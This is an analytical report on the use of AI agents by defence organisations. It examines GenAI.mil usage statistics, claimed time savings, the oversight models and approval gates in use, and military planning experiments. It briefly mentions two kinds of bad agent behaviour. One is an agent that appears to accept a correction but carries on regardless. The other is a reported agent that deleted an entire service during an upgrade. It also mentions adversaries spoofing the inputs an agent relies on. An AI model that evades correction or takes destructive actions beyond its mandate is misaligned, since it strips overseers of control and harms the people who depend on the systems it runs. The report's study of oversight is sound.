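# AI agents in military and defence organisations: reported productivity gains and requirements for human oversight

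## AI agents and the work defence organisations give them

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a stated goal in several steps using software tools. Defence organisations have begun to give agents office work, research, and parts of training and military planning. The United States has published the most about this. In March 2026 its Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025, opened an agent-building tool to its roughly three million military and civilian personnel. It also plans to give its operational commands agents that monitor intelligence feeds and propose what to do. Officials promise that agents will save a large amount of staff time and that people will stay in charge of decisions. These promises are in tension because checking an agent's work takes up some of the time it saves.

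### From chatbot to agent

An AI agent can carry out tasks, while a chatbot stops after answering a question. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) gives examples such as replying to emails, updating software, and collecting source material and drafting a report from it. The agent's language model only produces text. The software around it supplies a goal in ordinary language and a list of tools, such as a search function, a database query or an email program. The model generates a plan and then a request for one of the tools. The software runs that tool and returns the result as text, which the model uses to generate the next step. This repeats until the output meets the goal or the agent reaches a limit. A record of earlier steps serves as memory, for one session or longer. In larger systems, one agent passes parts of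 the job to others.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (Friar and Payne, 2025), a short review for the Department of Defense, adopts Shavit and colleagues' definition of an agentic system as one that acts consistently towards goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified its behaviour in advance. Being agentic is a matter of degree, and a system is more agentic if its goal and surroundings are more complex, it adapts better, and it does more without help.

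Some of the systems the Pentagon calls agents barely meet the definition. In DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*, Silas Schaeffer, a training specialist on contract to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described one he had built on GenAI.mil, the department-wide platform for generative AI. It produced a brief on personnel recovery news every morning but could not email it to anyone, even to him. It drew only on public sources and files he had uploaded, and it kept no memory between sessions. Schaeffer called the building tool largely a customisable chatbot builder, and a count of "agents" made with it will include some of these systems.

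Armed forces have used automation for decades, so how agents differ from older machines matters as much as how they differ from chatbots. In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) points out that a drone flying between fixed waypoints cannot misinterpret an instruction. An agent told to "watch the crossing and report anything unusual" has to interpret "unusual", and may do so differently from the operator. Agents also replan when conditions change, build a picture of the world from the evidence they collect, and chain tool calls in an order nobody fixed beforehand. Sahoo describes how each of these capacities could lead to a loss of control. For instance, a replanning agent may appear to accept a correction but carry on much as before, a failure for which Sahoo finds no equivalent in traditional automation. Sahoo infers these failures from what agents can do, not from a record of military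 accidents, so they are best read as a list of things to test for.

### A weekly activity report

Weekly reports look like one of the safer tasks to give an AI agent. MeriTalk reports that an Air Force official has suggested using AI for the "five bullets", a weekly list of five things done that the Department of Defense required from its civilian employees. An office could go further and build an agent to compile a one-page report on the work of a twenty-person section. This example is hypothetical, but real projects have similar aims. *Office AI Automation using Existing DAF-Approved Software* (Cui and Kennedy, 2026) presents an assistant for Air Force staff that generates reports, manages email, routes documents and organises assigned tasks.

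An officer might ask an agent for a one-page summary of the section's work this week, written for the division head. If the agent displays its plan first, the officer can see in a few seconds that it has interpreted "this week" to include next Monday. Otherwise, the officer discovers the mistake only after the agent has written a useless draft.

The agent then retrieves calendar entries, closed tasks and recent documents. The officer can check the list of places searched, which matters because wrong statements are visible on the finished page but missing ones are not. Retrieval also raises security concerns about the agent's authorised scope, which is the data, tools, systems and actions it has permission to use. Olness (2026), a programme manager in the defence standardisation office, says in the briefing *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research* that an agent on GenAI.mil inherits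 its user's permissions for the department's central data platform. This stops the agent from querying data the user is not allowed to see, but it can still combine several unclassified data sets into a picture that is classified. Olness tells users to watch for this risk when they put several data sets into one prompt.

Next, the agent merges and summarises the entries. It may count one exercise as two because it appears in two entries, or report a planned meeting as having taken place. The officer can check each line against the record behind it. Errors at this stage usually lead to some embarrassment and a correction. The last step is sending, where the officer can check the recipients and attachments. Errors at that step are harder to undo.

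In a hypothetical case where the page used to take an hour and the agent drafts it in a minute, the officer saves 59 minutes by not reading the draft, or 44 by spending a minute checking each of its fifteen lines. Looking for omissions means going back through the calendar and the task list, which took much of the original hour. The officer may sensibly skip that search for a weekly report. Skipping it is a worse choice if the division's staff feed the page into another agent that compiles the division's report, because nobody at that level attended the meetings and could spot the mistake.

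Olness describes a similar agent that would check a contractor's proposal to see whether the contractor had carried out the environmental tests that a military standard requires, query the data platform for the contractor's past rate of parts failures, and combine the two in a single risk report. He presents this as something users could build and does not report results from actual use. The stakes are higher here, because an error could lose a firm a contract or let a weak part through. Olness worries more about false correlations than invented text. For example, an agent might blame a standard for failures that a supply problem caused. He recommends searching the original document by hand, comparing the agent's summaries with the underlying dashboards or raw data, and having a colleague review the analysis before anyone acts on it. This advice is sound, but it leaves the analyst with a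 fair part of the work they did before.

### Options for a commander

The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announces agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders within seconds. Friar and Payne describe Thunderforge, a planning project for which the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit gave Scale AI a prototype contract in March 2025. Thunderforge is meant to generate several courses of action (complete options for carrying out a military task, from which a commander chooses) and run wargames on them.

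In another invented case, a commander has to keep a strait open to shipping without provoking a fight. The commander states the goal, and the staff can have the agent restate it before any work begins, because a misreading at this point would distort everything after it. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* reports that Army researchers regard communicating intent as a major scientific hurdle. In their planning testbed, COA-GPT, leaders direct the agent by drawing on a shared map.

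The agent then collects ship tracks, intelligence summaries and readiness reports. Organisations use an agent because there is so much of this material, which also means no one can check all of it. Analysts can check samples, as well as the age and origin of the reports the agent relies on most. An outdated track may send a patrol to an empty patch of sea. An opponent may also plant false reports or spoof sensors, which Sahoo lists among the ways to change an agent's interpretation while the commander's order stays authentic.

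The agent uses the filtered reports to produce an assessment, for example that two patrol boats have left port, radio traffic is up, and a neighbouring country is probably preparing to stop merchant ships. An analyst can ask what evidence points against this conclusion. A wrong assessment can lead forces to move against a nonexistent threat or fail to respond to a real one.

The agent then produces three courses of action, each with forces, timings and risks. Planners can verify distances and fuel with their existing tools. It is much harder for them to notice what the agent left out, such as a fourth option it never generated or a report it ranked too low to include. The commander can choose freely among the three, but the agent has determined which options are available. Once the orders go out, an error may lead to the loss of a ship, deaths or a war, and it may be too late to reverse it.

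An agent saves a staff drafting time, but the staff may still need an hour to properly examine options that the agent produced in seconds. Speed matters most when the staff does not have that hour, but the commander is then acting on work that nobody has checked.

### In the loop, on the loop, and approval gates

Officials usually describe the human role as "in the loop" or "on the loop". With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given action until a person initiates or approves it. The report agent drafts the page, but the officer must release it. The commander's agent drafts options, but no order leaves the headquarters until the commander approves one. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. The report agent would send its page every Friday unless the officer stopped it, and the commander's agent would scan, sort and raise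 alerts around the clock while a watch officer monitored it.

"Human in the loop" and "human on the loop" describe oversight of individual actions, and one system takes many actions. The commander's agent may have a human in the loop when a course of action is chosen and, at best, a human on the loop for the thousands of small steps in which it retrieves, ranks and discards reports. The department's assurance that commanders "remain in charge of every decision" can therefore be accurate even if software determines which reports they see.

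An approval gate is a point in a workflow that an agent cannot pass without a named person's consent. One gate before sending is probably enough for the weekly report. The commander's agent might need one before it redirects a surveillance aircraft and another before it passes a draft order to a subordinate unit. Breaking Defense retells a civilian case, first reported by the Financial Times, in which an agent had no such gate. An Amazon agent called Kiro purportedly handled a software upgrade by deleting the whole service and starting again, causing a 13-hour outage.

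Requiring human approval before every deletion is easy, but harm can also build up from steps that are each too small to need approval. To address this, Sahoo proposes giving every tool call *a* a score ι(*a*) between 0 and 1 for irreversibility. The scores add up as the agent works, and when the total, Σι(*a*), reaches a budget set by the commander, the agent pauses until a person re-authorises it. With a budget of 5.0, the figure Sahoo uses for each drone in a worked example, an agent whose calls each scored 0.2 would stop at the twenty-fifth call. The scheme is still only a proposal, and it depends on someone scoring the calls correctly and on the person checking before they re-authorise the agent.

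### The kinds of work, and where weapons begin

Most of the public examples are administrative. Google built the agent tool on GenAI.mil, and in the company's announcement, *Gemini for Government*, Kelly (2026) suggests using it for meeting papers, action items, award nominations and project checklists. DefenseScoop's *A first look at CDAO's new 'Wingman' work* (2026) describes a second platform, which combines language models with older scripted automation to handle repetitive, compliance-driven paperwork. Officials are trying out a program on it that writes job descriptions. Contracting guidance on DVIDS, the US military's media service, aims for a draft that is 70 to 90 per cent complete, which a contracting professional then questions and finishes.

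The label "AI tool" often makes it unclear which of these systems are agents. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes two such tools. Staff Sgt. Star is a chatbot that answers recruiters' questions, such as which waiver an applicant needs, from a library of approved Army procedures. The Spot Report Agent, which an Army captain's team built for the White House task force on the 2026 football World Cup, does part of a reporting process.

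In research and analysis, agents write descriptions of imagery, examine financial data and review strategy documents. Olness also lists comparing military standards with commercial ones. This work resembles administration, but an officer who signs a weekly report has first-hand knowledge of the events it covers, while the reader of an analysis often doesn't know enough to spot its errors.

Training analytics, the use of data from training and exercises to assess performance and adjust instruction, is the least publicly documented use of agents. The closest common use is writing after-action reports, which record lessons from an exercise or operation. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* lists these reports among the things personnel can now generate automatically. A human user is supposed to review the draft. Writing up lessons is only one part of training analytics, and it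 is little evidence that agents can judge how well a unit performed.

Decision support is analysis or options prepared for the person who will make a decision. It ranges from the staff estimate, a formal account of what an operation would require, to the commander's options described above. Weapons that select and engage targets are a different category, covered in the United States by a separate directive on autonomy in weapon systems. The department says that its commanders' agents do "not autonomously select or strike targets", but they do work within the targeting cycle, also called the kill chain, which runs from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. An agent that ranks possible targets for an officer with two minutes to decide still counts as decision support, though its errors can kill people. The Army is also seeking agents that go beyond advice and attack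 adversaries' computers with "minimal human oversight", according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026).

### Programmes in the United States and elsewhere

The American projects fall under the AI Acceleration Strategy, a memorandum of 9 January 2026 in which the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to become an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). The memorandum sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with one accountable leader and a first demonstration due within six months.

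| Project | Area | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | Agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to the kill chain |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Faster AI-enabled simulation |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
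| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Enterprise | Put commercial AI models in the hands of all personnel |
| Enterprise Agents | Enterprise | A playbook for building and deploying agents in office work |

Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and he wants new commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. Funding is to depend mainly on measures of usage and mission impact, which gives every office a reason to report high use. The published text contains no instructions on how people should supervise agents, so those have to come from other rules.

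India took a comparable step in October 2026, when the AI company Sarvam signed a five-year memorandum of understanding with the Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff as a framework for later projects. According to Rediff, citing a release on the agreement, Sarvam will develop applications for operations, training and decision support across the army, navy and air force, using shared models and shared infrastructure for agents. The focus areas include target acquisition, "with human oversight retained on operational decisions". That wording does not specify whether a person approves each action or only watches.

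NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System, the American command software from Palantir, for its Allied Command Operations in 2025. Outside the United States, armed forces have published little about which agents they use, and less about how well the agents work. China's military discloses even less about what it has fielded, so outside analysts rely heavily on procurement notices and articles in military journals. Most of the evidence is therefore American, and much of it comes from the officials and companies responsible for the programmes. It needs to show how much work an agent saves once a competent person has checked the result, and how much checking each task needs, given its stakes.

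## Usage figures and time savings reported by defence organisations

The most complete American figures on agents come from GenAI.mil. Officials have given many counts of users and agents but much less evidence of time savings. Simple calculations from those counts suggest more modest use than officials' speeches do.

### GenAI.mil and Agent Designer

The Department of Defense opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, promised that "3 million employees, warfighters, and contractors" would have AI on their desktops by the end of that week. Google's Gemini was the only commercial model at first. The department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model on 31 August 2026, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

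The platform runs on unclassified networks. Its models are authorised at Impact Level 5, the department's highest level for cloud systems that store and process sensitive unclassified data. A logistics officer can therefore upload an unclassified supply plan that is not public. The authorisation covers the security of the data, not the accuracy of an agent's output. Breaking Defense quotes Robert Malpass, a deputy chief digital and AI officer, praising a team that works on how to test the reliability of AI workflows, but gives no test results.

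James Mazol, the department's deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that the platform's models would also go onto the secret and top-secret networks (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) reports that Google's agent-building tool, Agent Designer, also started on the unclassified networks because, Michael said, most of the users are there. Users need no programming skill. They describe a task in ordinary language and answer the tool's questions until the task is clear enough for it to generate the agent. The agent can draw on several data sources, and its maker can share it with a team. Sharing spreads a good agent quickly, but it also means that a badly worded instruction produces the same mistake in every office that adopts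 the agent, where nobody may know what the maker wrote.

Staff who don't want to build their own agents can use ready-made ones. Engadget's *Google to Provide Pentagon with Gemini-powered AI agents* lists eight at launch, for jobs such as summarising meeting notes, building budgets and checking a proposed action against the national defence strategy. The last job requires judgement, so its results are much harder to verify than those of the other two.

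ChatGPT and Grok added similar tools under other names. According to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*, ChatGPT users can make "custom GPTs" and Grok users can save reusable "playbooks". Any later total for "agents" will depend on whether officials count these tools.

### Agents and sessions

The most useful figures come from an unnamed official, who told Breaking Defense in mid-April 2026 that staff had built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks and run more than 1.1 million sessions with them. Use was averaging about 180,000 sessions a week. A session is one use of one agent by one user.

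That averages about 11 sessions per agent (1,100,000 ÷ 103,000 = 10.7). The typical agent almost certainly had fewer, since Breaking Defense notes that a popular agent may account for thousands of sessions a week while a niche one runs once. As a hypothetical example, if 100 popular agents had 5,000 sessions each, the other 102,900 would share 600,000, or about six each. Some of those would probably be the maker testing the agent.

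Use per person was also low. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* reports that Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary in the research and engineering directorate, gave a figure of 1.2 million users on 23 April. At 180,000 agent sessions a week, that is an average of one session per user about every seven weeks. If a different person ran each session, 15 per cent of the platform's users, and 6 per cent of a workforce of three million, used agents in a given week. The true shares were lower, since some people surely ran several sessions.

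Use may also have fallen after the launch. More than 1.1 million sessions in under five weeks is an average of over 220,000 a week, but the official put the current rate at 180,000, roughly a fifth lower if both figures were counted the same way. Such a dip is normal for new software and is weak evidence of where use will settle, but it doesn't fit well with the official's phrase "remarkable adoption".

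If every session saved a full hour after checking, which is a generous assumption, the April rate would free 180,000 hours a week. That would be a worthwhile saving, equal to the working time of 4,500 people on a 40-hour week, but only 0.15 per cent of the workforce.

Later statements are harder to use. In a release of 23 June, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office claimed "hundreds of thousands" of agents (CDAO 2026). A week later the head of that office, Cameron Stanley, spoke of more than 100,000 custom agents (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). He may have been repeating the April number. Neither statement included a count of sessions, which matters more than the number of agents because someone who can make an agent in an afternoon may never open it again. Session counts are also limited, because they treat a draft that the user threw away the same as one that a general signed and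 sent.

### Daily users and one-time users

Officials use the word "users" both for people who use GenAI.mil daily and for people who have ever tried it. On 12 June 2026 Michael said that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reported 1.5 million daily users. Eleven days after Michael's remark, the CDAO wrote that over 1.6 million people "have used" the platform in its first six months. Michael's number looks like the same running total of everyone who had ever tried it.

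TechBriefly's *Google to provide Gemini AI agents to 3 million DoD employees* (2026) reports that 1.2 million people had entered 40 million prompts by 10 March. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026), citing an official post, puts the totals at 1.3 million people and just over 57 million prompts by 22 May. That is 44 prompts per person in more than five months, or about two a week. The platform received about 2.4 million prompts a week, compared with the 6.5 million it would have received if all 1.3 million people had entered one every working day.

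The same totals suggest that traffic fell in the spring even though the number of users rose. The platform received about 3 million prompts a week up to 10 March and about 1.6 million a week from then until 22 May. Part of the drop could be due to different definitions, because the March figure is for "unique" prompts and the May figure may leave out work done through agents. The post may also be older than the article, which would make the fall smaller.

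In September, Mazol distinguished more carefully between total and daily users. He told the DefenseTalks conference that 1.7 million of the department's three million people had used GenAI.mil and that about half a million used generative AI "pretty much every day". Half a million daily users would send at least 2.5 million prompts a week, and several times that if they rely on it as heavily as the label "power users" implies. That would require traffic to have grown considerably since May. It may have, since two more models are available, but Mazol's wording ("seem to be using") suggests that the daily figure is an estimate.

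That same week Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a much higher number from another senior official. Two million people cannot have used the platform in one week if only 1.7 million have ever used it. Mazol may have been quoting an old total, because Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, had already reported nearly that many on 2 July. The weekly number could also count visits or accounts. Until the Pentagon explains the difference, 1.7 million people who have tried GenAI.mil at least once is the safer figure, because the department's 31 August announcement also gave it as the number of unique users since launch.

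By that count, adoption was very fast and then slowed. Google Cloud reported that the platform reached one million users just over a month after launch, but the next 700,000 took until the summer. Some of these users had little choice. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that the Air Force is phasing out an older chatbot, NIPRGPT, in favour of the new platform. The CDAO moved its policy search engine onto GenAI.mil on 26 June, partly to bring in new customers. Glassman told DefenseScoop that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into the platform and that staff were "pressurized to use it". The January strategy also ties funding to measures of usage, so log-ins may reflect compliance as much as usefulness.

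The starting figure for the reported growth is also uncertain. Michael said there were 80,000 AI users in December 2025. Mazol gave the same figure for the start of the second Trump administration, eleven months earlier, and said those people used models built inside the department. The rise from 80,000 to 1.5 million therefore compares people who already worked with older tools to people who have opened the new one.

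### How many users have had training

TechBriefly reported on 11 March 2026 that 26,000 people had completed AI training since December. That was 2 per cent of the platform's users at the time and under 1 per cent of the workforce. Dataconomy adds that future sessions were full, so a lack of places as well as a lack of interest limited the number trained.

The figure of 26,000 people who had finished their course dates from the week in which Google announced Agent Designer, before most of the workforce could build an agent. It does not measure how many people have since learned to build or check one. By June, Michael was saying that 50,000 people had signed up for training and that there was a waiting list. Those 50,000 had not necessarily completed the training, and they were only about 3 per cent of the 1.5 million users he claimed.

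The department offers free training to all its employees, as the CDAO announced at launch, and Google runs its own sessions and office hours. Some people will also have learned from colleagues without appearing in any count, so the other 97 per cent cannot all be called untrained. But Hegseth directed all personnel to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use", according to eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google’s Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers*. Following that order on a contract or a budget requires some knowledge of where such agents tend to go wrong.

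Michael played down the difficulty by comparing the rules for GenAI.mil to those for a web browser, which employees can also use in ways that policy forbids. The comparison works for misuse but is weaker for honest error, because a browser does not write reports for employees to sign. Major Christopher Clark, who leads on AI for the Marine Corps, takes training more seriously, calling it "really the key" in MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD*. However, he was talking about getting hesitant Marines to use the platform, not about teaching them to catch its mistakes.

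### Claims of time saved

Most of the specific claims come from a few officials. Army Captain Ryan Hetrick and Air Force Captain Anthony McHugh lead the GenAI.mil Task Force, which sends technical experts to live and work with military units and build AI tools for them. MeriTalk reported that Hetrick described two of the task force's results at a conference on 6 November 2026. Michael and Glassman have both spoken about reports to Congress, and the CDAO has made broader claims in writing.

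| Task | Claimed change | Who claimed it | Reported by | Published support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber workflow, 101st Airborne Division | 100 hours to 15 | Hetrick, November 2026 | MeriTalk | Before and after times; no method, sample or quality check |
| Spot report, World Cup task force | About 20 minutes to 90 seconds | Hetrick, November 2026 | MeriTalk | Before and after times; no method, sample or quality check |
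| Yearly report to Congress | 200 staff hours to 5 | Michael, June 2026 | DefenseScoop | A rough baseline for an unnamed report; no sample or quality check |
| Another report to Congress | Finished in about a week by a smaller team | Glassman, April 2026 | DefenseScoop | No baseline; one case; the writers' own opinion of its quality |
| "Many tasks" | Months to days | CDAO, June 2026 | CDAO | No named tasks, baseline, sample or quality check |
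| Workflows of airborne units at Fort Bragg | Days to minutes | Research and engineering office, by July 2026 | Collins | No named tasks, baseline, sample or quality check |

The cyber workflow is the most informative case because Hetrick named the division and gave both times. He also said that the cyber officers involved helped to spread the agent's use, which suggests they found it useful. It is unclear what the workflow consists of, whether the 15 hours include time for a person to check the output, and whether they are an average or the best run. The task force was also measuring its own product, which its experts built in a tent at Fort Campbell beside the people who needed it. An office worker using Agent Designer without such help should expect to save less time.

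A spot report is a short message about something that has just happened. The tool for the World Cup task force produces one in 90 seconds, saving 18.5 minutes each time, and Hetrick says this gives officials more time to coordinate a response. The shorter delay probably matters more than the labour saved. If the 90 seconds include a human check, the checker has very little time to compare names, places and times with the original account. The whole process takes longer than 90 seconds if the check is done separately. Counts of wrong or corrected reports before and after the tool was introduced would be more useful than more precise timings.

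Michael's figure of 200 hours reduced to 5 is weaker evidence than it looks, because he did not name a report or claim that anyone had timed one. He was imitating an employee who discovers what AI can do and loads "all the papers" into it to get a draft. Five hours for a draft is believable, but a report to Congress commits the department to statements of fact, which someone has to confirm. That work probably took up some of the original 200 hours.

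Glassman's story concerns a real report and, unlike the others, addresses quality. A team that had lost people said it could not deliver a report as usual. He told them to use GenAI.mil, and about a week later they called the result "the best report we've written in the past five years". They may well have been right, but they were judging their own work for a senior official who admires the tool and had told them to use it. Nobody has published a congressional reader's opinion of the report.

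When DefenseScoop also asked about measurement, Glassman replied that there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, just as nobody could fully measure what offices gained when word processors replaced typewriters. This is a fair point about effects spread thinly over a whole department, but a poor excuse for not measuring the gains on a report that the same office writes every year. The office could log the hours spent on each edition and ask a reader to compare one written with AI's help and one written without it, without telling the reader which is which. A proper trial would also compare similar staff with and without the agent.

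According to Collins, the department sent Congress around 1,400 reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. If each report in 2020 had taken 195 fewer hours, the full saving implied by Michael's example, the total would be 273,000 hours a year, or about 150 full-time jobs at 1,800 hours each. That would be noticeable in the offices that write the reports, but averaged across the department's three million people it is about five and a half minutes each per year.

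"Months to days" and "days to minutes" raise a different problem, because they may measure elapsed time rather than staff working time. A form that takes three days to get through a headquarters may need only forty minutes of anyone's attention and spend the rest of the time in inboxes. An agent that cuts the three days to ten minutes would save only half an hour of work. The faster turnaround is a real benefit, but it does not free staff for other tasks. The Fort Bragg claim is also ambiguous. As Collins relays it, the task force's members joined the 82nd Airborne Division and XVIII Airborne Corps "to reduce workflows from days to minutes", which could equally describe an aim or a result.

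The same caution applies to a plan that Stanley described at the end of June. Software needs a security approval called an authority to operate before the department can use it, and he said the process can take up to two years. Edwards reports that the department is piloting agents to write the compliance documents. How much the agents can help depends on how much of that time is spent writing, and no figures from the pilot have been published yet.

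Users' opinions are mixed, which fits the modest session counts better than the claims made in speeches. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* found that early users praised GenAI.mil for memos, slides and award packages. Others doubted that it could do much more, and some officials worried about invented facts and sensitive information. These comments date from the platform's first months, before Agent Designer, so they apply only to its use as a chatbot. They suggest that time savings are most likely for documents that follow a fixed format and that the writer already understands.

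### Research uses

Agents could save more time in research than in paperwork, because so much research consists of searching. The clearest documented example is GAMECHANGER, the policy search engine that the CDAO moved to GenAI.mil in June. It holds more than 50,000 defence policy documents, and the CDAO says it often cuts research time "from months down to hours". The CDAO gave no baseline, sample or quality check with this claim. The claim also concerns an AI-supported search engine that existed before the move, so it is not evidence that agents save time.

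The claim is plausible if it refers to finding the right documents. A lawyer looking for every directive that mentions a certain kind of contract could once have spent weeks writing to different offices. The lawyer still needs as long as before to read the results and decide which rule prevails when two conflict. If the search misses a directive, the lawyer saves time but may give the wrong advice.

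Other research uses are further from a measured result, because they are suggestions with no reported times. The department offers Grok to its buyers for market research. Michael has talked about using AI in weapons design to speed up the creation of "digital twins", simulated versions of a weapon that engineers can test before building anything. A baseline would be especially hard to set for design work, since no two weapons pose the same problem, but checking quality might be easier than it is for a policy paper because engineers can compare a simulation with a physical test.

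### Working out the net saving

The published claims subtract the new time from the old and stop there. A fuller account has to include the work that the agent creates. For one task, measured in staff hours:

*S* = *O* − (*A* + *C* + *p* × *R*)

Here *S* is the net time saved and *O* is the time the task took before. *A* is the time staff spend on it with the agent, *C* is the time spent checking the result, *p* is the chance that someone has to redo the work, and *R* is the time redoing it takes.

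This example uses Hetrick's figures for *O* and *A* and invented values for the rest. The old workflow takes 100 hours and the new one takes 15, checking takes another 10, and one result in ten is so poor that staff redo all 100 hours of work by hand. Expected rework is then 0.1 × 100 = 10 hours, and the net saving is 100 − (15 + 10 + 10) = 65 hours. The headline saving, which leaves out checking and rework, would be 85 hours. If Hetrick's 15 hours already include checking, the net saving on these assumptions rises to 75 hours.

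An agent that works much faster than a person can save time even if it often fails. In this example, it still breaks even when three in four results need redoing. Short tasks leave less time for checking and rework. If an agent cuts a spot report from 20 minutes to 90 seconds, with two minutes of checking and a 5 per cent chance of starting again (both figures invented), the average saving is 15.5 minutes. The person then spends longer checking the report than producing it. If a careful reviewer needed ten minutes, the saving would fall to 7.5 minutes.

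Building an agent also takes time. If it takes *B* hours and staff use the agent *n* times, the build adds *B*/*n* hours to each use. At the April average of 11 sessions per agent, an agent that took five hours to build and test would add 27 minutes per use, more than the whole saving on a spot report. If a thousand people share an agent, the build time per use is almost zero. The many agents that run once or twice could easily take more time than they save, even if they work well, although their makers may learn something useful.

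Staff tend to keep spending time on checking agents' work. Army Cyber Command is building agents for its own networks, and its commander says in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) that people still check the agents' work every day. A formula in hours also leaves out computing costs. Stanley said in September that the department does not have the computing capacity for AI "getting put into everything", and that it must choose smaller models where they will do. In June, DefenseScoop reported a request for close to $30 billion for supercomputers and related infrastructure in the 2027 budget. That money would serve far more than office agents, so it cannot be charged to GenAI.mil, but saving hours with AI still requires some spending on computing.

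The formula can also overstate savings, because *p*, the chance of rework, covers only the failures that someone notices. An office that never checks will record no checking time and no rework, and will report the full 85 hours. Its real saving is found by subtracting the hours lost to errors that got out. Let *H* be the hours needed to put one such error right later, and suppose again that one result in ten is bad. If *H* is 50, skipping the check saves 85 − 5 = 80 hours on average, more than the 65 hours saved by the office that checks. If *H* is 300, skipping the check saves only 85 − 30 = 55 hours.

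With these invented numbers, checking saves time overall if an undetected error wastes more than 200 hours and the check catches every bad result. Real checkers miss some, partly because people tend to accept what a machine gives them, so the benefit of a check is smaller than this calculation implies. A garbled weekly report wastes far less than 200 hours, but a false statement to Congress or a cyber workflow that overlooks an intruder could waste far more. Where a mistake could kill someone, hours are the wrong unit for *H*, and a commander has to decide on other grounds how much checking to demand.

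## Measured studies of planning, training and software work

Studies that compare people working with and without AI are more informative than officials' before-and-after times, which give little information about the quality of the work. The main studies of planning are the US Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which software produced options far faster than people did. There is less evidence on training, because military projects have mostly reported how realistic the AI is rather than how much trainees learn. The best data on finished output come from civilian software development, where AI raised activity much more than it raised the number of products released.

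### Speed and quality in DASH 1 and DASH 2

Battle managers take in information from sensors, guide aircraft and coordinate missions from a command post. In a DASH experiment, developers build software for one of the decisions battle managers make, and the managers then try it in simulated combat at an unclassified site in Las Vegas.

DASH 1, an Air Force experiment in April 2025, covered decisions about what to do with a particular unit or object, such as striking an enemy or resupplying a friendly force. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with software that four companies and an in-house team had just written. Average decision time fell sevenfold with the software. It also responded to more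 than twice as many problems as the people alone and generated three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". Henley writes for an Air Force public affairs office, and Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* notes that the figures came from an "initial analysis".

Every crew did the unaided run first, so they had already had some practice by the second run. Practice could explain part of the sevenfold change, though it is unlikely to explain all of it. The Air Force could have removed this problem by having half the crews start with the software. Henley also doesn't give the number of crews, so it is hard to tell how much the result depends on one or two fast crews.

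DASH 2, an experiment held in July 2025, focused on matching weapons to targets. Six companies and an in-house team watched crews work without help and then built their tools. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds, generated 30 times more options than people working alone and was about as accurate. In an hour, two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem, which is far more than a crew could read.

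Major General Robert Claude represented the Space Force on the team running the experiment. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he says the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while a human staff produced three in about 16 minutes, but that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. A tired officer skimming ten plans might miss this error, even though someone who knows the weapon would spot it.

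By Claude's numbers, the software is 400 times faster per plan, but the advantage is much smaller if a person has to check each plan. According to the official account, 70 per cent of recommendations were valid in one case, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to over 90 per cent. Suppose that 70 per cent of both human and machine plans are valid, and that a check takes two minutes (an invented figure) and is always right. A crew that checks plans one by one until it finds a valid one will check 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, on average. This takes about three minutes with the software. By hand, it takes about ten and a half, because the crew also spends just over five minutes writing each plan. The software is then between three and four times faster, which is still a large benefit in combat.

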